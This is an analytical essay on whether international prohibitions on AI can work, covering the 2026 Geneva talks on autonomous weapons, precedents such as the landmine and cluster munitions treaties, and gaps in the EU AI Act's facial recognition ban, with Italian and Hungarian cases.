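The best reply is that humanitarian law works by holding people responsible, and autonomy makes that harder. Suppose a commander sends out 100 drones to attack military trucks, using software that identified trucks correctly in 99% of tests. One drone destroys a milk lorry and kills the driver. To convict the commander of a war crime, a court would normally need to find intent or, under some laws, recklessness. It would probably find neither, and the programmer may never have heard of the operation. The state might owe compensation, but nobody would go to prison. 青原 sides with Russia's critics, saying that existing international law fits autonomous weapons poorly and leaves gaps over responsibility for war crimes.

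Russia has also joined the specific ban on blinding lasers that states had agreed in 1995, even though humanitarian law had long forbidden weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. This is a good answer to the claim that humanitarian law needs no additions, but it does not show that a ban on autonomous weapons would work without Russia.

### The cost of holding back alone

Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers use to hack computers, is for American laboratories to keep their lead. The general argument is that a state that complies with a prohibition loses ground to one that does not. If one country's laboratories are nine months ahead of a rival's but stop for a year while the rival carries on, they restart three months behind.

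This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but treaty supporters want both countries to stop, with inspections so that neither has to trust the other. The argument also does not apply to bans on practices such as social scoring, which give a country no advantage over its rivals.

Bessent puts the understanding with Xi in this category and says that requiring a human in major operations has "nothing to do with competition". That claim seems too optimistic, because the Qiushi essay points out that automated command systems speed up decisions, so an army that waits for a human could be slower than one that does not.

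States can avoid complying with a ban alone by agreeing that it will start only once named rivals have joined. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests, for example, cannot take effect until 44 particular countries ratify it. This condition gives each of them a veto, and the treaty is still not in force because several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

The competition argument is therefore hard to settle in the abstract. States need not wait for everyone if a prohibition can do some good while a major power stays outside it. But if outsiders cannot detect cheating, a government that expects its rival to cheat has a good reason to refuse a treaty even if the rival has signed it.

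### Lines that go out of date

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, included no rules specifically for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add some. Critics of fixed prohibitions expect new technology to keep forcing such changes, and they are probably right about thresholds based on computing power. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today will take about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would then miss a system as dangerous as the ones it was written for, and it might still catch a large but harmless weather-forecasting model.

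Voluntary agreements can take much less time than treaties. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. Its supporters can also argue that companies know their own systems best and can change a safety test as soon as they learn it does not work.

But companies can also weaken voluntary norms. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promises about weapons and surveillance, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Technical standards can be slow too. European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for standards to support the AI Act. 青原 complains that negotiating a single global technical standard can take years, which counts against standards as much as against treaties.

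A binding text can include a procedure for updating it. In 2019, members of the chemical weapons treaty agreed to add the novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one of these agents in the English city of Salisbury. That pace was reasonable for chemistry, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

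A better reply is that many red lines don't need updating. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would mean the same thing in ten years, however good the models become. The objection is therefore a reason to prohibit uses rather than set numerical limits. How much it weakens the case for capability thresholds depends on whether countries can find a measure of dangerous ability that stays useful for longer than a count of operations.

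### Who could vote out a global regulator

If officials in Geneva could prohibit an AI system that doctors in Ohio rely on, voters in Ohio would have no way to remove those officials. Trump appeals to this worry when he uses the phrase "globalist scheme", and critics of the EU's reach abroad have a similar worry. China and Russia, which do not hold competitive national elections, base their argument on sovereignty instead.

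Treaties usually answer this objection in part. Governments choose whether to join, national legislatures often have to approve, and members can leave. The chemical weapons treaty lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Inspectors who apply a list that legislatures have approved also have much less power than officials who can write the list.

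This reply conflicts with the one about updating, because the more easily experts can change a prohibition, the less the original vote in a national parliament matters. One compromise would let experts revise technical details, such as which laboratory tests a developer must run, but send every new prohibition back to national legislatures. This is a choice about treaty design, so it can be judged without knowing how well verification works.

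Leaving limits to each state does not give voters full control either. Brazilians cannot vote out the foreign companies whose models they use. At the same General Assembly, President Lula said a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", Xinhua reports. President Macron of France argued that every region should build its own computing power and models, and be able to audit the systems it uses. He also wants more international cooperation, so he sees national capacity as a reason to take part in common oversight rather than a substitute for it. His plan would give countries more control than a right to refuse treaties does, but few could afford it.

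### Developing countries' concern about access

Developing countries have a different reason to be wary. A few developed countries hold 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures that 青原 cites. As a result, 青原 argues, most developing countries have little influence over the agenda or the standards and must adapt to rules others write. 青原 also criticizes some countries, without naming them, for imposing unilateral export controls and forming clubs that bypass the UN.

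China has its own interest in saying so, because it is the target of American chip controls and hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. But the worry is much older than China's AI industry. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers and required all other members to do without the weapons, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

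A badly designed AI prohibition could repeat this. Suppose a hospital in Accra downloads a free model and adapts it to Ghanaian languages. A treaty then bans the open release of models that capable, because criminals could also use them to attack power stations. The Global Call's example about the uncontrolled release of AI agents could lead to a rule like this. The hospital would have to rent a similar model from a foreign company, which could raise its prices or withdraw the service. People in Accra might be safer from cyberattacks, but they would lose more from the ban than people in countries with their own AI companies.

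President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned the General Assembly that AI could deepen inequality. He offered a global AI hub to apply the technology to health, food security and climate change. Such help could be part of a treaty, as nuclear assistance was. Kenya and South Africa joined the leaders' appeal of September 2026, which includes a similar request.

This concern is mostly about who writes the rules, not whether there should be any. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted demanding AI bills, and a ban on social scoring or mass surveillance would not take anything away from their hospitals. Capability thresholds and restrictions on open release are harder cases, because they could take away models that hospitals use. The best response is to draw the line narrowly around the dangerous ability so that hospitals can keep their models, which is possible only if countries can measure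 that ability separately from the useful ones.

A threshold would also have to apply to systems that already exist. If a company in California could keep a model it trained before the treaty, but a laboratory in Nairobi could not build the same model ten years later, Kenya would have little reason to sign.

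## Whether prohibitions can work when major powers refuse them

The longest test of whether prohibitions can work when major powers refuse them is the attempt to ban autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Most participating governments now want binding rules, but Russia and the United States do not, and the forum's rules allow either country to block an agreement.

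### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. The five so far deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

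The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. The rule covers agendas and reports as well as protocols. Its main advantage is that military powers have little to fear from joining, because nobody can outvote them. All the main military powers belong to the convention.

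The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held three years of informal meetings before a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles but no rules. In a joint statement read out by Switzerland (2021), sixteen countries, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said the outcome of that year's talks had "disappointed us deeply".

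In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments could work on the text without agreeing whether it would ever bind them. The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text", which the experts revised at each session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording was provisional, because the experts had agreed that no part of the text would be final until they had settled all of it.

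Support for moving on to negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned for a treaty since 2013, counted more than 70 countries that held this view, 66 of them parties to the convention.

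That month UN Secretary-General Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), repeated their 2023 appeal for states to agree on a ban by 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously (The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. It needed everyone's consent, and Human Rights Watch's *un talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down".

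### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's Review Conference was due to make the next decision in November. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

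The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. Much of the bargaining took place in private.

A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported the faster one. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates the result, because Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and a government that is open to negotiations has not promised to sign any resulting treaty. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up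 about three-quarters of its members, more than enough under almost any voting rule except consensus.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the text changed over the final two days. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the news agencies' reports match his account on the main points.

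| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
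| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" but finally accepted "elaborate" instead (Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026)). The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

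Losing the word "negotiate" was probably the least important of the losses, though most of the commentary has been about it. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later that committee's work became a binding treaty. Giving up "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because a protocol is binding by definition and "prohibitions and restrictions" at least guaranteed that the text would forbid something.

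Under the mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Thöni expects the group to work out which weapons international humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The experts will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia or the United States could object to a draft in the group and again when the parties meet to adopt it.

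The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons "a significant step forward" (press release quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ministry acknowledged that most of the work remains and that the consensus rule had ruled out the binding mandate most states wanted (Corriere del Ticino (2026), *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*). The ICRC (2026) called the same outcome a "failure to launch negotiations". Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric (2026), *ICRC president*).

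Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The new mandate is progress on paper, since it calls for an instrument and sets a date, while the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. But no government has committed to a binding result, and a state that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 is unlikely to accept a protocol in 2028 unless its interests change.

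### What made earlier prohibitions work or fail

The same convention has banned a new weapon by consensus before. In 1995 its first Review Conference agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyesight, but the Pentagon changed its policy a few weeks before the conference. Russia, China and the United States have all since joined the protocol.

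The countries that accepted the protocol against blinding lasers gave up very little. Hardly any army had these weapons in service, and the protocol still allowed lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Commanders also did not want their own soldiers blinded. Autonomous weapons are already more useful than blinding lasers were. If the enemy jams an ordinary drone's radio link, its operator loses control, but a drone that picks its own target can carry on. A narrow protocol, for instance against weapons that hunt people rather than vehicles, might have a better chance than a general ban, though any army fighting infantry would probably still object.

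The landmine campaign gave up on the convention after a similar disappointment in May 1996, when the parties restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited every government that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. The rules of the 1997 conference in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines in Korea, and pulled out when the others refused. Russia, China and India also stayed out, but 122 states signed the treaty that December.

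The treaty achieved a lot without them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that make such mines has fallen from about 50 to about a dozen. Much of the benefit went to people in countries such as Mozambique and Cambodia, where mines left from civil wars were killing farmers. Those countries could clear their fields whether or not the United States and Russia had signed.

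The treaty has been much less durable among members that fear attack by a non-member. Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. About 160 members remain, but many of them never expected to need mines.

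Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. In November 2006 the parties to the convention failed to agree on negotiations, and Norway started separate talks. Eighteen months later, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. Its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. The ban still had some effect on industry outside its membership. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs because political opposition had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

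The consensus rule later helped protect this ban. In 2011 the United States and other military powers wanted a protocol to the old convention that would have outlawed only older cluster munitions, giving legal cover to newer ones. About 50 states objected, and the proposal failed. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could block a text the same way in 2028 if the experts produce one that merely repeats existing law.

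Unlike these breakaway treaties, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, puts a lot of pressure on outsiders. Its members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exporting to them soon afterwards. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside to protect its manufacturers would therefore have lost most of its foreign customers. Developing countries that joined could delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund paid much of their costs. Every country eventually joined.

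This success, which supporters of AI red lines often cite, came in unusually favourable conditions. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community were all members when the protocol took effect in 1989. Chemical companies were developing substitutes and stood to profit from selling them. The trade measures worked on smaller countries that needed access to large markets, and nobody had to try them on a superpower.

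The UN's cloning treaty failed because governments disagreed about how much to ban, not because of a veto or because a major power wanted to clone people. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce babies, which hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the whole subject. In 2005 the Assembly instead adopted, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, the non-binding declaration that the Global Call lists as a precedent.

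A treaty banning only the cloning of babies might well have passed, but states that wanted a broader ban preferred no treaty to one that might look like approval of research cloning. AI red lines could fail the same way if governments that agree on nuclear launch decisions insist on settling mass surveillance in the same treaty.

### How much two holdouts matter

Whether a treaty is worth having without the major powers depends on how much of the danger comes from them. Suppose each of ten states has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a global disaster, for example by releasing an AI model that helps someone start a pandemic. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 percent a year. If eight states join a treaty and eliminate their share of the risk while two refuse, the total falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.0 percent,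 a reduction of nearly four-fifths.

Now suppose the danger is concentrated in two states, which have a 4 percent chance each, while the other eight have 0.25 percent each. The total risk is almost the same as before, at 9.7 percent. But if the eight stop, the two holdouts still leave a risk of 1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup>, or 7.8 percent. The same treaty now removes only about a fifth of the danger. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 64 percent to 56 percent.

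A treaty could even fail to reduce the total risk. If developers moved from the eight members to the two holdouts and raised the risk there from 4 to 5 percent each, the total would be 9.8 percent, slightly more than before anyone signed. But a treaty can also influence states that never join it, as the landmine ban seems to have done for a while. If it led each holdout to halve its risk to 2 percent, the total would be 4.0 percent.

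These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Frontier AI is probably closer to the concentrated case, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. That could change as other countries catch up or adapt models that anyone can download. The more states that can cause a disaster, the more a treaty among willing states would achieve, but the harder it would be to get all of them to join.

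Use prohibitions mostly concern a different kind of harm. Suppose the same ten states have 50 million people each, and eight of them ban social scoring. The ban protects 400 million people, and it protects them just as well if the other two states score all their citizens. A ninth member would extend the protection to another 50 million. Governments have no reason to wait for the major powers before banning such a practice, and one that says it must wait is probably looking for an excuse.

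Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between these cases. If Austria joins a ban, people are safer in countries that its forces might have attacked or that would have bought its weapons. But the ban doesn't protect Austrian soldiers from autonomous weapons used by countries outside it. This is why governments far from any likely war find the argument for a partial ban more persuasive than Estonia's government does.

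### Routes around a veto

States can avoid the consensus rule by moving the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. For example, in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

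The Assembly can also start negotiations on a new treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. States formally negotiated that treaty in only a few weeks, and 122 voted for it. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. A ban on autonomous weapons could have the same problem if only states with no plans to build them join.

There already appear to be enough votes for such a move. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, seven fewer than supported the October 2026 resolution. But Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 text merely encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges", because its sponsors did not want to undercut the experts in Geneva. Many governments vote for resolutions that require nothing of them. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until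 the end of 2028.

A group of states could instead negotiate a stand-alone treaty, as Canada and Norway did. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think governments should be ready to consider a process outside the consensus framework. Such a process would need a government willing to host and pay for the talks, and a rule that lets a majority adopt the text. The seven countries behind the October proposal are the obvious candidates to start such talks, but none has announced any.

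If talks began early in 2027, such a treaty could be open for signature by the time the experts decide what kind of text they have written. The landmine ban was ready to sign nineteen months after the convention's parties failed to agree on one, and the cluster munitions ban took just over two years. Governments could negotiate the treaty while continuing the talks in Geneva. The prospect of a stronger treaty might make Russia and the United States more flexible there, although it did not have that effect with landmines.

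The hardest drafting problem would be military alliances. Germany and Belgium plan to fight alongside American forces, which may use weapons that the treaty bans. The cluster munitions treaty deals with this by allowing members to join operations with non-members, provided they do not use the weapons themselves or expressly ask for them when the choice of weapon is theirs. Most NATO members would stay out of a treaty that lacked such a clause, but the clause could let them benefit in battle from weapons they have promised never to use.

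Members could also use trade measures to put pressure on countries that stay outside the agreement. This would be difficult for autonomous weapons, because drones use ordinary cameras, motors and processors that manufacturers sell by the million. Trade measures are more promising for frontier AI, because some stages of its supply chain have very few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed to supply only countries that accept a limit on self-improving AI, any country that refused would find it much harder to build large new data centres.

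The coalition probably could not use this power against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can restrict where they go, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for their defence. China has been developing its own equipment for years because of American export controls, and new restrictions would give it another reason to continue. The coalition might succeed with a medium-sized country that wanted to host developers leaving countries with stricter laws. That would prevent the kind of displacement that made the treaty worthless in the calculation above, but it would not reduce the risk from the United States and China, the two largest sources.

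For frontier AI, then, an agreement between the United States and China would achieve more than any treaty without them. In the concentrated example, if the two large states halved their risks to 2 percent each and the other eight did nothing, the total would fall from 9.7 to 5.9 percent, a bigger improvement than if all eight small states stopped completely. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is far too vague to have such an effect, though it does involve the right countries.

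The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a precedent for starting with the main powers and adding others later. After years of failed talks on a wider ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the treaty in less than two weeks in Moscow that July, then opened it to all countries. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Radioactive fallout still dropped sharply, because the countries that had carried out most of the atmospheric tests had stopped them. The three governments left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad and which they wanted to continue.

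An American-Chinese agreement on AI would probably be similarly narrow. The two governments would choose limits that suited them both, and countries without frontier developers would have little influence over the terms. Other governments could make the deal harder to abandon by turning its terms into a treaty that they and the two powers join. The agreement would do less to limit autonomous weapons, because Russia, Israel and many smaller countries can build them without American or Chinese help. The 98 states would still need their own treaty on those weapons.

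## Whether exceptions and weak enforcement undo a common rule

States that accept the same text can still end up with different rules. The EU is a good test because its 27 members share one AI law, one Court of Justice and a Commission that can sue any of them. If exceptions and patchy enforcement make the rule differ between EU members, a global treaty with weaker institutions would probably be no more consistent.

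### Live facial recognition by police

The EU ban on live facial recognition applies only if four conditions hold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The system must identify people at a distance, rather than check that a traveller matches a passport. It must also work without significant delay, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The ban covers a railway company that scans faces on behalf of the police, so the workaround that defeated Alder's law would fail in the EU. It does not cover a shop that looks for known thieves for its own purposes.

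Even when all four conditions hold, police may use the technology for three purposes:

- a targeted search for a missing person, or for a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, provided that national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years

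These exceptions apply only in a member state that has passed a law specifying which of the purposes it allows, for which of the listed crimes, and which court or independent authority approves each use. In a country without such a law, the ban on live police use is complete.

The Act therefore produces different rules in different countries by design. Environmental crime, for example, is on the list. If dumping toxic waste carries up to five years in prison in one country and up to three in its neighbour, only the first can let its police use live cameras to look for the culprit, even though both are applying the same article correctly.

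The written procedure is demanding. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval before each use. In a real emergency they can start first, but must ask for approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, the rule that police may look only for "targeted" individuals is weak because the word is vague enough to include people who are not formally suspects.

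Searches of recorded video are a much larger gap. The ban on live use protects demonstrators from being stopped on the spot, but not from being identified from a recording a few days later. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) points out that suspicion of any crime is enough to justify a retrospective search. Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament, complained before the Act passed that late changes would let police search recordings without court approval (Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*).

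The final Act contains some rules for these searches. The digital rights network EDRi expected them to apply from mid-2026, and argued in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that police could not lawfully search recordings until national law met the new conditions. But the rules are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for this kind of system to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

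### Crime prediction and emotion recognition

The ban on predicting crime covers only assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that AI may still support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Police may also use AI to predict where crimes will happen, or who will commit administrative offences.

Suppose a program ranks 10,000 young men in a city by age, address, nationality and debts, and police visit the top 100. The Act prohibits this. The manufacturer then adds previous convictions to the formula. The Commission's guidelines require any extra element to be real, substantial and meaningful, so a token input would not make the ranking lawful. If convictions accounted for a third of the score, a court might have to decide whether the ranking was lawful, and police could keep using the list in the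 meantime. Police could also avoid the prohibition by ranking streets instead of people and sending patrols to the top ten. The patrols would still encounter many of the same young men, even though the program profiled nobody.

A flawed system can fall outside the ban. Dutch probation officers used a program called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. OxRec used criminal history as well as personal circumstances, so the ban probably did not cover it. The justice ministry had to tell the probation service to adjust the program or stop using it.

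The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education. A call centre may analyse customers' voices for anger, but not those of its operators on the same calls. A school may not use software to detect boredom in pupils' faces, though police may use similar software on a suspect in an interview room.

The Act's exception for safety reasons is also open to argument. AlgorithmWatch lists tiredness among the states that employers may not infer, but the Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical condition rather than an emotion. A device that wakes a drowsy lorry driver therefore falls outside the ban even without the exception. An employer who wants to detect angry drivers would need the exception, and could reasonably argue that anger makes people drive badly. The same argument could extend to almost any job that involves machinery.

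### The exclusion of national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. A company that sells the same system to both the police and a security service must still comply. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines on crime prediction do not explain how to distinguish law enforcement from national security.

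The EU AI Act lets police use live facial recognition for certain crimes, including terrorism, if a judge approves. But countering terrorism is also the main job of many security services. A government could give its security service a separate set of cameras, and none of the Act's conditions would apply to them.

AlgorithmWatch argues that this is not a blanket exemption, because EU governments must justify each use under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A 2020 Court of Justice ruling gives this argument some support. The court held that France could not avoid EU privacy law simply by invoking national security when it made phone companies store customers' data. But the ruling depended on the companies' involvement, so a security service that runs its own cameras would find it easier to stay outside EU law, leaving national courts and the European Court of Human Rights to supervise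 it.

### How practice differs between member states

Italy shows how a government can use the exceptions to a ban to build a working system. In late July 2026 a European Commission spokesman rebuked Italy over its draft decree on police facial recognition, saying that using the technology in public spaces fell under "a clear prohibition" (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026). The government promised to respect EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote. When the committee met again, it asked that the "competent magistrate" authorise live use, and the opposition walked out before the vote (Cinelli, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026).

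Italy's cabinet approved a revised decree on facial recognition on 4 August. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026), it kept the basic scheme but required both a prosecutor and a judge to check requests, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and gave the data protection authority a larger role. Within two months Italy had switched on a live system. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is monitoring how such systems affect privacy, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026).

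The spokesman oversimplified, since the Act lets Italy permit some live use. But the warning seems to have helped. It came while the governing parties were already arguing among themselves, and within a week the decree had stronger safeguards, without a fine or a lawsuit. A common text can influence a government that wants to appear law-abiding. But the Act did not produce a common rule, because police in a member state without such a law would break the ban by doing what Italian police now do.

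Some governments have also used less freedom than they sought. France led the campaign for wider exceptions, but its law allowing AI-assisted cameras at the 2024 Olympics excluded facial recognition.

Enforcement varies at least as much as the rules. Many countries were slow to name a contact point, and an authority may legally exist but still have no inspectors. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that a separate body may supervise police systems. The police could therefore answer to an office that has little to do with the regulator of chatbots.

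The Commission gained its own enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce rules on prohibited practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This should help with large AI companies but is unlikely to help much with police cameras, which remain mainly the responsibility of national authorities.

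By December 2026, sixteen months after authorities could first enforce the AI prohibitions in Article 5, no fine for violating them was publicly known. By contrast, France fined Google €50 million under the EU's data protection law eight months after that law took effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because data protection authorities already existed in 2018. The lack of fines could also mean that companies withdrew banned products, but without inspections, nobody can tell whether it reflects widespread compliance or widespread neglect.

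Under the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone who suspects a violation can at least complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account when it plans its work. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this right. It is much more useful to an employee who can see the emotion recognition software on a desk than to a pedestrian who does not know that a camera has compared their face with a police list.

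### Hungary's facial recognition law and the banned Pride marches

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament, where Viktor Orbán's party had a majority, changed the law so that police could ban Pride marches. People who attended a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The changes also let police use automated facial recognition for any petty offence, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). Hungarian rights groups say the obvious aim was to frighten people away.

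If the system was live, it clearly violated the Act, because joining a march has nothing to do with missing people or imminent attacks and did not carry a four-year prison sentence. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's monitor for the AI law, said at once that the plan would breach it (Zsiros (2025), in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*).

The European Commission was more cautious. Its spokesman said it would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. But it also said its assessment depended on whether police used live or retrospective recognition, as Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports. Campaigners thought the text of the Hungarian law settled that question. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* concludes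 that police could film marchers, identify them and investigate them on the spot, and that even jaywalkers would be at risk. Nearly 50 groups urged the Commission to intervene before the Budapest march.

The dispute was about a delay of a few minutes or hours. If police photograph a marcher and identify them five minutes later, the Act probably treats the system as live, because a short artificial delay does not take it outside the ban. If they identify the marcher the following week, the ban does not apply. A government that wants to intimidate marchers can therefore wait, because a fine that arrives by post will still discourage people from marching next year.

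The timing also helped the Hungarian government. Budapest's march took place in June 2025, weeks before national authorities gained the power to enforce the ban. Even after that, Hungarian authorities would have been the first responsible for enforcing it, and Hungary's government had asked for the surveillance.

The law did not keep people at home. Police banned the march, but well over 100,000 people came, and the organisers put the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000. Prosecutors later charged a mayor and an activist over the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs, but dropped both cases in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026).

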